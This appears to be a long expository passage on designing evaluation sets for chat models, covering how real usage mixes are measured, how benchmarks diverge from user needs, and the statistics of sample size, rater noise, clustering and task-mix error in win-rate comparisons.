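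OpenAI's seven topics don't include health. Its classifier has a category for health, fitness, beauty and self-care within practical guidance, but a factual question about a medicine could also count as seeking information, and a letter to an insurer as writing. OpenAI mainly sorts conversations by what the user wants done, and Rutgers by subject. A developer who matches an evaluation set only to OpenAI's topics could therefore include the right number of how-to questions without any about illness.

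The measured share of a task depends heavily on how it is defined, even within the same conversations. When the Rutgers team used a classifier for any health content, including emotional support, the health share rose from 10.2% to 22%. Emotional support made up a fifth of those conversations, or about 4% of the total. Chatterji and colleagues found that 1.9% of ChatGPT messages were about relationships and personal reflection. They also mention a 2025 ranking, compiled from posts on Reddit, Quora and elsewhere, that put therapy and companionship first among uses of generative AI. They think its sources were unrepresentative, which seems right, because people tend to post about experiences they find remarkable and seldom about routine tasks such as shortening an email.

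Estimates of how much people use chat models for programming also differ widely. Chatterji and colleagues contrast their figure of 4.2% for ChatGPT with 33% in a study of Claude, Anthropic's chat model. But the 4.2% is a share of all messages, while the 33% is a share of work-related conversations. Technical help, which includes calculation and data analysis as well as programming, made up just over 10% of ChatGPT's work messages in July 2025. On that basis, the gap is roughly threefold instead of eightfold. Chatterji and colleagues attribute part of it to differences between the people who use the two products.

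The unit of counting can produce differences of this size even when behaviour is the same. For example, ten people might use a chat service on the same day. Nine of them hold one conversation each and send two messages about cooking. The tenth holds three conversations about programming and sends twenty messages in each. Programming then makes up 77% of the messages, 25% of the conversations and 10% of the users. The share of messages suits a developer who wants to know what takes up the system's time, and the share of users suits one who wants to please as many customers as possible.

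Chatterji and colleagues report shares of messages, but they sampled one message per conversation, so long conversations were no more likely to be selected than short ones. They then weighted the sample to match each day's total traffic. Rutgers counts conversations and sometimes people, and these two measures can differ widely. For example, 10.2% of conversations were mainly about health, but 49% of the panel had at least one conversation with health as a main or secondary subject.

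Requests also vary by country, language and season. Multimedia requests were 7.8% of ChatGPT messages worldwide in the second quarter of 2026 but more than 10% in Brazil and Colombia. More than half of ChatGPT's active users now write mainly in a language other than English, most commonly Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic. In the Rutgers panel, which covers only the United States, questions about schoolwork rise in late August and fall by half over the winter break, so a developer who samples prompts from December's logs will get too few of them.

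"End users" can therefore mean adults with personal ChatGPT accounts, Americans willing to share a year of conversations, employees on a company plan, or programmers who never use a chat interface. A single prompt set can't match all of these populations.

### Public logs as a source of prompts

OpenAI and Rutgers publish totals but no conversations, so researchers who need actual prompts often turn to WildChat or to LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations from the group behind Vicuna and Chatbot Arena. Both datasets come from people who used a free site for trying out models, and these people may well include a larger share of enthusiasts and programmers than ChatGPT's billion users do. Both datasets came out by 2024, before much of the change described above.

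A developer could combine the two kinds of record. Chatterji and colleagues released labels for 100,000 WildChat messages, made with the same classifier they used on ChatGPT messages. The developer could draw prompts from these in the proportions that Signals gives for the current month. The resulting set would have the right shares of tutoring and programming, as OpenAI defines them. But the requests in each category would still come from WildChat's users, and nobody has shown that their tutoring questions resemble those on ChatGPT.

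On one subject, climate change, there is some evidence that different logs contain a similar mix of questions. Liu, Xie and Jiang (2026), in *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change*, used a language model to pick out 1,706 climate questions from WildChat and 1,331 from LMSYS-Chat-1M. They added 3,033 questions that members of the French public had asked a specialised climate chatbot, then sorted all the questions into 25 topics. They compared the proportions using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two mixes are identical. Each pair of sources scored between 0.94 and 0.98.

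That is closer than one might expect from such different sites. But the filter had already removed everything unrelated to climate, so the result doesn't show whether the logs contain similar amounts of programming or fiction. Liu and colleagues also found that questions on four Reddit climate forums closely resembled those people ask chat models. A developer with no logs for a specialised subject might start from such a forum, though it will contain few requests to edit a letter or fix a spreadsheet.

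### Benchmarks compared with use

Liu and colleagues collected these questions to compare them with ClimaQA, a benchmark whose questions a language model had generated from textbooks. Experts had checked one part of the benchmark. The researchers labelled each question by its topic, its purpose and the form of answer it required.

The benchmark's questions were very different from users' questions. The share about atmospheric science was about 63 percentage points higher in the benchmark than among users, who asked far more about climate policy and the energy transition. In the benchmark, 60% of questions were fact lookups, around 40 percentage points more than in the logs. Users more often wanted advice or help with writing, and they expected paragraphs or lists, while benchmark questions required a term, a short statement or a multiple-choice answer. These differences in purpose and form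 remained when Liu and colleagues looked at atmospheric science alone, so the benchmark's narrow choice of topics didn't cause them.

Liu and colleagues conclude that current climate benchmarks do not match what users need. Their evidence covers two parts of one benchmark, ClimaQA, which is meant to test graduate-level climate science, so its mix of tasks should be expected to differ from a public chatbot's. The comparison does show that a high ClimaQA score is poor evidence about a system's advice on home heating, though a developer might assume otherwise because the benchmark is about climate.

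Miller and Tang (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, made a broader comparison. They began with a study of more than 18,000 Danish workers and took from it the job tasks that ChatGPT could plausibly halve the time for. They grouped these by hand into six capabilities, then checked the grouping against data on over four million Claude prompts sorted by occupational task. For each of the 100 commonest tasks, they decided which capabilities it required. Many tasks required more than one, so the shares add up to well over 100%:

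| Capability | Share of use among the 100 commonest tasks | Benchmark found |
|---|---|---|
| Technical assistance | 65.1% | Yes |
| Reviewing work | 58.9% | No |
| Generation (drafting, new ideas) | 25.5% | Yes, after a wider search |
| Information retrieval | 16.6% | Yes |
| Summarisation | 16.6% | Yes |
| Data structuring (such as reformatting references) | 4.0% | No |

Miller and Tang listed about twenty benchmarks that AI companies cite when they release models, which together covered three capabilities. In a wider search, they found two tests of generation but no widely used benchmark for reviewing work or structuring data.

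The gap for reviewing work looks serious because the capability is relevant to more than half of the use they counted, but part of the gap comes from their method. They assigned each benchmark only to the capability it tests most directly, while a task could belong to several. For example, correcting errors in existing software counts as both technical assistance and reviewing work, but SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can repair faults in real programs, counts only as technical assistance. The gap is more convincing for reviewing prose. Editing or critiquing a supplied text was the most common kind of writing request in the ChatGPT data, which supports the importance of this capability.

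The usage shares also depend heavily on who uses Claude. Miller and Tang suspect that technical work is overrepresented because developers exchange many messages with a model over one problem. That would inflate a count of messages, but Chatterji and colleagues describe the same data as shares of conversations. If they are right, a long exchange counts once, and the explanation works only if developers also start more conversations than other people.

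The 100 most common tasks accounted for just over half of the Claude prompts, and the 500 most common for just under 80%. An evaluation set with one prompt for each of those 500 tasks would still leave out tasks that make up just over a fifth of the prompts.

*BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) presents a search tool that helps developers find benchmark items relevant to a particular use. The developer describes the use in ordinary words, and a language model turns the description into three sample test questions. The tool then searches about 70,000 items from more than twenty benchmark collections for similar ones, and a judge model removes those that are clearly off the subject. Ten language-technology practitioners rated the relevance of retrieved items, with three ratings per item.

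The tool did well on school-style subjects such as law or marketing, where the judge model rated 89% of the top 20 results at least partly relevant. For concrete requests derived from records of Claude use, such as tips for winter gardening, the figure was 56%. Items picked at random were relevant 30% of the time for the subjects and under 5% for the concrete requests. Diddee and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks contain few items for such requests. The search may also be worse at finding them, and it is impossible to tell the two explanations apart from the percentages alone.

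Slightly changing a task description can reveal gaps in test coverage. When Diddee and colleagues replaced "programming in Python" with "programming in Go", another widely used language, the number of available test items dropped sharply. A company whose engineers write Go could therefore choose a model using a "coding" score based almost entirely on Python. Similarly, BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, has a task called Hindu Knowledge that covers the hierarchy of deities but not the origins of sacred texts.

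They also ranked models on different items for the same use. Some models near the top on the multiple-choice Hindu Knowledge questions came close to last on HellaSwag items about Hinduism, in which a model chooses a plausible continuation of a text. The two tests differ in format as well as in the knowledge they require, so the reversal may have little to do with Hinduism. A developer who wants a chatbot to explain the religion to visitors has no good reason to trust either ranking, because neither test measures how well a model explains things.

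## How many prompts and ratings it takes to tell two models apart

Even a prompt set with the right task mix can mislead if it is too small. Suppose two developers each draw 120 prompts independently and at random from the target use. They will still get somewhat different win rates for the same two models, because their prompts differ and raters disagree. Statistical theory predicts how large these differences tend to be, and so how many prompts a comparison needs.

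### The standard error of a win rate

Let p be the probability that a rater prefers system A's answer on a randomly drawn prompt, leaving out ties. Each comparison scores 1 if A wins and 0 if B wins. This score has an average of p and a variance of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for evenly matched systems and still 0.24 at a win rate of 60%. Averaging n independent comparisons divides the variance by n. The square root of the result is the *standard error*, the typical distance between the observed win rate and the true one:

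SE = √(p(1 − p)/n) ≈ 0.5/√n

With 100 comparisons, the standard error is about five percentage points, and halving it takes 400 comparisons. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the observed rate. Intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate in about 95% of repeated studies.

In the earlier example of the company with 120 prompts, A won 66 (61%) of the 108 comparisons that had a winner. The interval runs from about 52% to 70%. If the prompts were a fair sample, the company could conclude that people prefer A, but A's lead could be tiny or very large.

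### A rule for the number of comparisons

A developer planning a study has to choose a significance level and a power. The *significance level*, usually 5%, is how often the test finds a difference when the models are equally good. The *power* is how often it detects a real difference of a given size.

At the 5% level, the test declares a winner when the observed win rate is more than 1.96 standard errors from one half. If the true preference margin is δ, the observed rates scatter around 0.5 + δ. For 90% of them to pass the threshold, δ must exceed it by another 1.28 standard errors. So δ = (1.96 + 1.28) × 0.5/√n, which gives

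n = (1.96 + 1.28)²/(4δ²) ≈ 2.63/δ²

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, recommends this formula for planning human preference studies. It gives the following numbers:

| True margin δ | True win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 70% | 66 |
| 0.10 | 60% | 263 |
| 0.06 | 56% | about 730 |
| 0.03 | 53% | about 2,920 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of comparisons. Accepting 80% power lowers the constant from 2.63 to 1.96, so a margin of 0.10 takes 196 comparisons. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of judge models that favour their own medical answers, separately calculates 114 observations for a win rate of 65%, close to the 117 from the rule with the 2.63 constant.

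The rule counts only comparisons with a winner, each on a different prompt. If one comparison in five is a tie, it takes about 330 prompts to get 263 comparisons with a winner.

With 108 decided comparisons, the company had 90% power to detect only margins of about 0.16 or more. If A's true margin had been 0.05, the company would have found a significant difference less than a fifth of the time. To be significant, the observed margin would have had to be at least 0.094, nearly twice the true one, which is why small studies tend to exaggerate the differences they find.

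### How close real systems are

Lee used human votes from Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench to see which margins occur in practice. After removing ties, Lee kept the 34 pairs of Arena systems with at least 200 votes and all 15 pairs from MT-Bench. The table gives their margins and the votes needed for 90% power:

| Position among the pairs, closest first | Arena margin | Votes needed | MT-Bench margin | Votes needed |
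|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 0.082 | 395 | 0.047 | 1,175 |
| 25th percentile | 0.190 | 73 | 0.187 | 75 |
| Median | 0.321 | 26 | 0.285 | 32 |

In half of the Arena pairs, the better system won more than 80% of the votes, and 26 votes are enough to detect a lead of that size. Close pairs need many more votes, and two versions of the same model will often be close.

Six of the 34 Arena pairs had margins of 0.10 or less. Lee says that such pairs need 500 or more judgments, but the paper's formula gives 263 at a margin of 0.10. It reaches 500 only when the margin falls to about 0.072, the median for the six pairs. Pairs in this group therefore need at least 263 judgments, and a typical pair needs about 500.

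These figures are rough because there are few close pairs. Lee's 95% interval for the Arena 10th percentile runs from 0.057 to 0.186, which corresponds to a range of about 810 votes down to 76. The individual margins are uncertain too. With 200 votes, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points, so the three closest MT-Bench pairs, with a median margin of 0.037, may not differ at all. Lee also found margins of 0.10 or less in 27 of 66 pairs on BigCodeArena, where voters can run the programs the systems write. But that analysis includes pairs with as few as ten votes, for which the standard error is about 16 percentage points.

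Even a very large collection of votes can contain few for each pair of models. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) uses a public release of 140,000 Arena votes on more than 1,200 pairs, an average of fewer than 117 votes per pair. That is enough to detect a margin of about 0.15 if each pair is considered separately.

Lee suggests running a pilot of 30 to 100 decided comparisons and putting the observed margin into the formula. In Lee's example, a pilot of 50 gives a win rate of 56%, so the full study needs about 731 comparisons. However, the 95% interval for that pilot runs from 42% to 70%, so the true margin could be zero, or it could be 0.20, which takes only 66 comparisons to detect. Developers would be safer basing the sample size on the smallest margin that would change their choice of system.

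### Whether a better choice of prompts saves ratings

Lee also asked whether a developer could use fewer ratings by concentrating them on certain types of prompt. The information each rating provides is roughly proportional to the square of the margin for its prompt type. Lee measures this information with KL divergence, a standard measure of how easily data can distinguish two probability distributions.

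A developer who doesn't know where two systems differ has to allow for the worst case, in which they differ only on the type of prompt with the fewest ratings relative to its share of the target use. Allocating ratings in proportion to each type's share keeps any type from being underrepresented. Lee proves that no other allocation does substantially better in the worst case.

If the differences are concentrated in a few types, a two-stage plan can do better. The developer rates a few prompts of each type, then spends the remaining ratings on the types with the largest observed margins. Lee tested this by resampling existing votes. It brought no average gain on Arena but raised the average detection rate on MT-Bench from 6.7% to 8.1%. Both rates are close to the 5% expected from a test at the 5% level when the systems are identical, so neither plan detected much in this experiment.

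These results also don't show which system is better overall, which is what most developers want to know. Suppose A wins 70% of comparisons on code and 30% on letters, and each makes up half of the target use. By Lee's measure the systems differ considerably, but their overall margin is zero. A developer who must choose one system for both tasks needs the overall margin, and rating only the task types with the largest differences would give a misleading estimate of it.

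Lee also suggests that curated sets such as MT-Bench make differences easier to detect, but in Lee's main results MT-Bench has smaller margins than Arena at all three percentiles. MT-Bench does better in a separate comparison with equal numbers of votes, though the median test statistic there implies a margin of about 0.34, which is inconsistent with the 0.285 in the main results.

Lee attributes MT-Bench's supposed advantage to smaller variation in results from prompt to prompt. For pairs of systems that appear in both sources, the median variance between prompts was 0.102 on Arena, about one and a half times the 0.066 on MT-Bench. But almost every Arena prompt had only one vote for a given pair, so the Arena figure includes disagreement between raters. Lee counted this rater noise separately for MT-Bench, as 0.015. Including it raises the MT-Bench figure to about 0.081 and reduces the difference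 from 0.036 to about 0.021.

The variance of a win-or-lose score is p(1 − p), which falls as the margin grows, so lower variance isn't really an explanation. The evidence that curation saves ratings is therefore weak, and Lee warns that margins from curated sets may not carry over to open-ended use.

### Why more raters can't replace more prompts

Suppose now that a study has P prompts and R ratings for each. Some prompts favour A and others favour B, so the share of people who would prefer A differs from prompt to prompt. Call the variance of that share τ². People also disagree about the same pair of answers. Call the average variance from this disagreement σ². The variance of the win rate is then

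τ²/P + σ²/(PR)

Extra raters reduce only the second term, so even unlimited ratings leave a variance of τ²/P.

For two evenly matched systems, τ² and σ² add up to 0.25. If τ² is 0.06, σ² is 0.19, and the smallest margins that a study can detect with 90% power are:

| Prompts | 1 rating each | 3 ratings each | 10 ratings each | Unlimited ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
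| 250 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 805 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

On these figures, an 80-prompt set such as MT-Bench can't reliably detect a margin below about 0.09, however many people rate the responses. With AlpacaFarm's 805 prompts, the limit is about 0.03. Ten ratings on each of 80 prompts take as much rating time as one rating on each of 800, but the smallest margin they can reliably detect is 0.10, compared with 0.06 for the 800 prompts.

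The value of 0.06 for τ² is a plausible assumption. It is close to Lee's 0.066 for MT-Bench, which may include some rater noise because there were few votes per prompt. It also fits the AlpacaFarm data, where Dubois and colleagues found that one rater agreed with the majority of three others 66% of the time. For evenly matched systems, a τ² of 0.06 implies agreement of about 65% to 67%. If τ² were 0.03, the limit for 80 prompts would be 0.06 instead of 0.09.

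The first term matters only if the developer wants to draw conclusions about other prompts. In its *New Report* of February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) introduced the terms *benchmark accuracy*, for performance on the questions in the test, and *generalized accuracy*, for performance on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

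Part of τ² comes from chance in the answers, because a system may answer the same prompt well one time and poorly another. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how generating several answers to each question reduces this noise. In an example with right-or-wrong answers and evenly spread difficulty, two answers per question cut the variance of the score by a third, and six cut it by five ninths. The limit in this example is two thirds, because the remaining variance comes from the choice of questions.

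Wang (2025) compared many pairs of models in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* and found that noise from generating answers was usually larger than noise from choosing questions. If this also holds for open-ended requests, giving each rater newly generated answers would help more than having all raters judge the same two answers. Wang's data come only from tests of correctness, so this remains to be shown for human preferences.

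The formula also assumes different raters for each prompt, but most studies use the same few people throughout. Suppose that raters' individual win rates for A vary with a standard deviation of five points. Three raters then leave a standard error of 2.9 points even with unlimited prompts. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) simulated this problem with real safety ratings in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. When they kept the same raters across items, one comparison had a p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no real difference) of 0.045. Drawing raters separately for each item ignored the repeated raters and lowered the p-value to 0.019, making the evidence look stronger than it was.

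When two models are compared by win rate, a fixed budget is better spent on more prompts than on more ratings per prompt, because rating errors in opposite directions cancel. More ratings can be better when the measure is how closely a model's outputs match human ratings on each item, for example the absolute difference between the two averages. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) used measures of this kind in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, and found in simulations based on real rating data that as many as 100 ratings per item can be a better use of a fixed budget than more items. When an item has few ratings, noise in the human average adds to the difference, and the excess doesn't cancel across items.

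In *Forest vs Tree*, the follow-up study by Pandita, Korn and colleagues, the best split between items and raters also depends on the measure. Measures based on a majority vote need many items with few raters each, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds*.

### Comparing systems on the same prompts

In a side-by-side comparison, both systems answer the same prompt, so neither has an easier set. A study that scores answers one at a time can get much the same benefit by subtracting one system's score from the other's on each prompt and computing the standard error of the differences. The variance of a difference is Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B), so pairing reduces the standard error when both systems tend to do well on the same prompts.

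If two models' scores have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, pairing them by question halves the variance of the difference. Because of an arithmetic error, Miller's worked example uses a reduction of one third and gives 969 as the number of questions needed to detect a three-point difference in accuracy with 80% power. With the correct reduction, the number is about 727.

Pairing also matters when a study compares every system with a fixed baseline, as AlpacaFarm and HREF did. The difference between model A's and model B's win rates against the baseline includes noise from both win rates. On 805 prompts with one rating per comparison, an unpaired analysis can detect a difference as small as about eight percentage points. If A's and B's results have a correlation of 0.5 across prompts, a paired analysis can detect a difference of about six.

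On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang finds that an unpaired comparison of two models needs a difference of 11 percentage points to reach significance. Pairing the results by problem reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging over many answers to each problem reduces it to between 2 and 4. A preference study is unlikely to gain as much, since people would have to rate all the additional answers.

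### Prompts that resemble one another

Prompts from the same writer, document or template tend to produce similar results, so each adds less information than an unrelated prompt would. This section has so far ignored that and treated every prompt as an independent draw. If prompts come in groups of m and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, called the *design effect*.

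The company's four employees wrote 30 prompts each. With a correlation of only 0.05 between prompts by the same person, the design effect is 2.45, so the 120 prompts give about as much information as 49 independent ones.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how sharing templates affects scores on school mathematics problems. For sets of 100 problems, the standard deviation of the score between samples was 2.7 percentage points when each problem had its own template and 9.2 points when the problems came from ten templates. The 95% confidence intervals that ignored the shared templates contained the true score only 51% of the time.

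The effect can be much smaller when items in the same group have little in common. In a test of repairs to real software, Qiu found a correlation of about 0.04 between tasks from the same project. Forty tasks from two projects gave about as much information as 26 chosen at random. How alike one person's prompts are in a preference study has to be measured, but a developer can reduce the risk from similar prompts by recruiting more writers.

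A developer can also use *clustered standard errors*, which treat each group as a unit instead of each prompt. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. But the method needs a fair number of groups. Qiu used a similar correction, resampling whole templates, and with ten templates the intervals still contained the true score only 85% of the time. Four employees are too few for any such correction to be reliable.

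Lee reports that correlation between judgments had a negligible effect on the Arena results. However, the check covered only correlation between votes on the same prompt, and over 99.9% of prompts had just one vote for a given pair of models. It couldn't have detected similarities between prompts or between votes by the same person.

### Several comparisons at once

If ten systems were equally good and a developer tested all 45 pairs at the 5% level, about two tests on average would wrongly show a significant difference. The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) applies it when planning the sample size, using a level of 0.017 for three comparisons per group.

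The correction raises the number of comparisons needed for each pair, but not enormously. Detecting a margin of 0.10 with 90% power takes 263 comparisons for a single test, 338 per test for three tests, 372 per test for five and about 516 per test for 45. The developer can save ratings by naming the few pairs that matter before seeing the results.

Differences between the systems are harder to detect on individual tasks because each task has so few prompts. With the company's twenty prompts per task, even without a correction, the test can reliably detect a system's lead only if its true win rate is at least about 85%. The claim that A is better at emails would therefore need far more evidence than the company collected, unless A's lead on emails was very large.

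### Intervals for small sets

The usual 95% interval relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent scores is approximately normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue against using it for sets of fewer than a few hundred items. In their simulations of 100-question tests, with true success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

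The normal-approximation confidence interval for a win rate fails most obviously when one model wins nearly every comparison. If model A wins all 20 comparisons, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point at 100%. If A wins 18 of the 20, the 95% interval runs from 77% to 103%, although a win rate can't exceed 100%.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend two alternative intervals for simple win rates. The Wilson interval includes every true rate that a test would not reject given the observed result. For 18 wins out of 20, it runs from 70% to 97%. For a Bayesian interval, the developer starts by assuming that all win rates are equally likely, then updates that assumption with the data. Given the same starting assumption, the developer can also state the probability that A is better.

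The choice of interval hardly affects the company's overall result. The Wilson interval for 66 wins out of 108 also runs from about 52% to 70%, because the win rate is close to one half and the sample isn't tiny. The choice matters more for the company's six separate tasks. Neither simple interval corrects for related prompts, but Bowyer and colleagues also provide Bayesian versions for paired and grouped data. In their simulations of grouped questions, only the Bayesian version that accounted for the groups had the right coverage at every sample size.

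### When the difference is not significant

Suppose the company had instead found 64 wins for A and 56 for B, with no ties. A's win rate is 53%, with a 95% interval from 44% to 62%. The difference isn't significant, but the data are compatible with people preferring A in three comparisons out of five, which could matter a great deal to the company's customers. The result therefore doesn't show that the models are equally good, or that the company can choose the cheaper one without losing quality.

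Lee makes the same point about inconclusive studies in general, arguing that many had too few ratings to detect the differences they were testing for. A non-significant result is informative only alongside its confidence interval or the smallest difference the study could reliably have detected.

To show that two systems are practically equal, a developer first has to decide how large a difference would be unimportant. If that is five percentage points either side of a 50% win rate, the whole 95% interval for the win rate must lie between 45% and 55%. Even if the systems are exactly equal, a study needs about 1,300 decided comparisons on independent prompts to have a 90% chance of meeting this standard. A set of 120 prompts can't meet it, because even at a win rate of exactly 50% the interval runs from 41% to 59%.

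## How much error a wrong mix of tasks adds

Adding prompts reduces sampling error, but it can't correct a wrong mix of tasks. If a developer writes too many coding prompts and then makes the set ten times larger in the same proportions, the estimate becomes more precise but still applies to users who ask for that much code. The error from a wrong mix depends on how far the set's task mix is from the real one, and on how much one system's lead over the other varies from task to task.

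### The error and its bound

For each task k, let v_k be its share of the prompt set and w_k its share of the target use. Let d_k be system A's preference margin on that task, now with a sign, so that it is positive when people prefer A and negative when they prefer B. As the set grows, A's measured margin settles at Σ v_k d_k, while its margin in the target use is Σ w_k d_k. The difference is

error = Σ (v_k − w_k) d_k

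The number of prompts doesn't appear in this formula, so the error stays the same however large the set becomes.

Both lists of shares add up to 1, so the differences v_k − w_k add up to zero. Subtracting the same constant from every margin therefore leaves the error unchanged. If that constant is the midpoint between the largest and smallest margins, no remaining margin is further from zero than half the range. This gives the bound

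|error| ≤ ½ Σ |v_k − w_k| × (d_max − d_min)

The half-sum is the share of prompts that the developer would have to replace with prompts for other tasks to match the target use. It can be large even for a set that once matched. In Rijo's figures for ChatGPT, writing's share fell by 12.7 percentage points between July 2024 and September 2026, and technical help's share fell by 8.9. A developer whose set matched the earlier mix would have to replace at least 21.6% of its prompts. If A's lead varied by 0.25 between topics, the error could reach about 0.05.

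The range of the margins is harder to estimate from a small set. With ten prompts per task, the standard error of each task's win rate is about 16 percentage points. Eight tasks with identical true margins would show a range of about 45 percentage points by chance. A developer who puts the observed range into the formula will usually get a bound that is much too wide.

### A larger set can favour the wrong system

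Suppose people prefer B by 0.20 on coding and mathematics, and prefer A by 0.05 on everything else. In a set with 25% technical prompts, which is MT-Bench's share, A's margin is

0.25 × (−0.20) + 0.75 × 0.05 = −0.0125

and B wins. In the ChatGPT data of Chatterji and colleagues, programming, calculation and data analysis together made up 7.6% of messages. With that share, A's margin is

0.076 × (−0.20) + 0.924 × 0.05 = 0.031

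and A wins. The error is 0.0435, which is exactly the bound, because 17.4% of the prompts belong to the wrong task and the margins differ by 0.25.

The table shows how often A, the better system for these users, would come out ahead if each prompt had one rating and there were no ties.

| Prompts | A ahead with 25% technical prompts | A ahead with 7.6% technical prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 41% | 71% |
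| 250 | 35% | 84% |
| 805 | 24% | 96% |
| 10,000 | 1% | over 99% |

If the mix of tasks is wrong, a larger set makes the wrong choice more likely. At 80 prompts, the standard error is 0.056, which is larger than the error from the mix. The two are equal at about 130 prompts, and at 805 the error from the mix is about two and a half times the standard error.

### How much rankings vary between tasks

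In real votes, one model's lead over another does differ by task. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) sorted the prompts behind 135,634 votes from LMArena, a later name for Chatbot Arena, into 53 categories and compared the ranking of models in each category with the overall ranking. The rank correlation was above 0.93 for applied engineering and home maintenance, but 0.70 for web front-end programming and 0.60 for data processing and analysis. None of the eight Claude models was in the top 20 overall, but three were in the top five for data processing.

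Noise explains some of this. An average category has fewer than 100 votes per model, which leaves a standard error of about six percentage points once ties are removed. Noise can't explain the strongest case, the model minimax-m1, which ranked 19th overall but first in mathematics, with 138 wins and 30 losses.

About 30% of the LMArena prompts concerned programming and AI, so the overall ranking is partly a ranking for programmers. Jung and colleagues built a tool that lets people choose and weight the categories themselves. They tried it with only ten practitioners, so there is little evidence yet that it leads to better choices.

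### When the mix makes no difference

If A leads by the same amount on every task, the range of the margins is zero, so a wrong mix adds no error. If A leads on every task by different amounts, a wrong mix changes the size of its overall lead but not the winner, because any weighted average of positive numbers is positive. *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (2021) connects this rule, known as the sure-thing principle, to Simpson's paradox, in which a system that is better in every category looks worse overall.

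Simpson's paradox can arise when two systems are tested on different mixes of tasks. Suppose A beats a common opponent 60% of the time on code and 80% on letters, while B wins 55% and 75%. If 80% of A's prompts are code but only 20% of B's are, A wins 64% overall and B wins 71%, although A is better at both tasks. This can't happen when both systems answer the same fixed prompts, but it can on a public site where each visitor's prompt goes to only two models.

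A developer rarely knows that one system leads on every type of task, but a measured lead larger than the bound is enough to conclude that the system also leads in the target use. With the shares and margins in the MT-Bench example, any true lead above 0.0435 on the set would also be a lead in the target use.

### The argument that rankings carry over

Some researchers think such mismatches matter less than they seem to. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2026) concludes that the main scientific product of benchmarks is the ranking of models, rather than their scores. In a shorter article of the same title, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he explains that accuracy changes even between similar datasets, while models often rank in the same order on very different ones.

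Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, built an image-recognition dataset as large as ImageNet but as different from it as they could make it. Its 1,000 classes don't occur in ImageNet, and its images come from the web, with labels that nobody checked. They trained nine network designs on it from scratch, from AlexNet to recent ones. Accuracy ranged from 57% to 85% on ImageNet and from about 40% to 60% on the new dataset, but the nine designs ranked in the same order on both. Each design's improvement over earlier ones was also about the same.

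Rankings should be more stable than scores when the mix of tasks changes. Suppose system A scores 9 out of 10 on easy tasks and 5 on hard ones, and system B scores 8.5 and 4.5. Changing the share of hard tasks can move both averages by several points, but A always leads by half a point. The order can change only if the gap between the systems differs between types of task. Experiments with text are consistent with this. *Benchmark Transparency* (2024) varied the make-up of test data and found less effect on rankings than on scores. *SHELF* (2026) ranked 24 embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers, on sorting texts by subject, and got similar orders from an artificial collection and two natural ones.

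A win rate compares two systems on the same prompts, so any difficulty they share has already cancelled out of the error Σ(v_k − w_k)d_k. The stability of rankings therefore gives a win rate no further protection against a wrong mix of tasks.

Quanta Magazine's interview with Hardt, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), introduces him as someone who believes that AI benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable. In his own article, he limits the argument, writing that the old stability of rankings doesn't extend to benchmarks that combine many tasks for language models. One reason is that developers train their models on different data, so some have had more training on a given task. He also writes that adding weak models to some of these benchmarks can change the order at the top. That can happen when a leaderboard averages ranks or win rates over all opponents,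 but not in a direct comparison of two systems on fixed prompts.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, measured how much rankings are affected by differences in how well models have been trained for each benchmark. They ranked 61 language models on 24 benchmarks and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. With the models as released, the average tau was 0.52, which means that two benchmarks put about 76% of pairs in the same order on average. Tau was only slightly higher among mathematics benchmarks (0.55) and among tests of language understanding (0.54). After every model received the same extra training for each benchmark, the overall average rose to 0.76, or 88% of pairs in the same order.

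The result helps explain why ImageNot worked so well, since Salaudeen and Hardt had also given every design the same training data. But a company choosing a chat model usually can't retrain the candidates for each task, and its customers will use them as they are. A model trained heavily on code is better at code, so the mix of tasks matters. Zhang and colleagues accept that testing models as released is still useful for judging how they perform in use. Their benchmarks were mostly multiple-choice, and none of the models had more than 14 billion parameters, so the 0.52 figure may not apply to preferences between today's chat models.

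Datasets meant to measure the same thing can give different results. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) found inconsistent rankings across tests of coreference, the ability to tell which expressions in a text refer to the same person or thing. In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo discusses the rebuilt ImageNet test, which used a new, harder sample of the same task. Scores fell, but the order of the models stayed the same. Koyejo warns that the order can still change if developers train for the test to different degrees, or if the test has become too easy.

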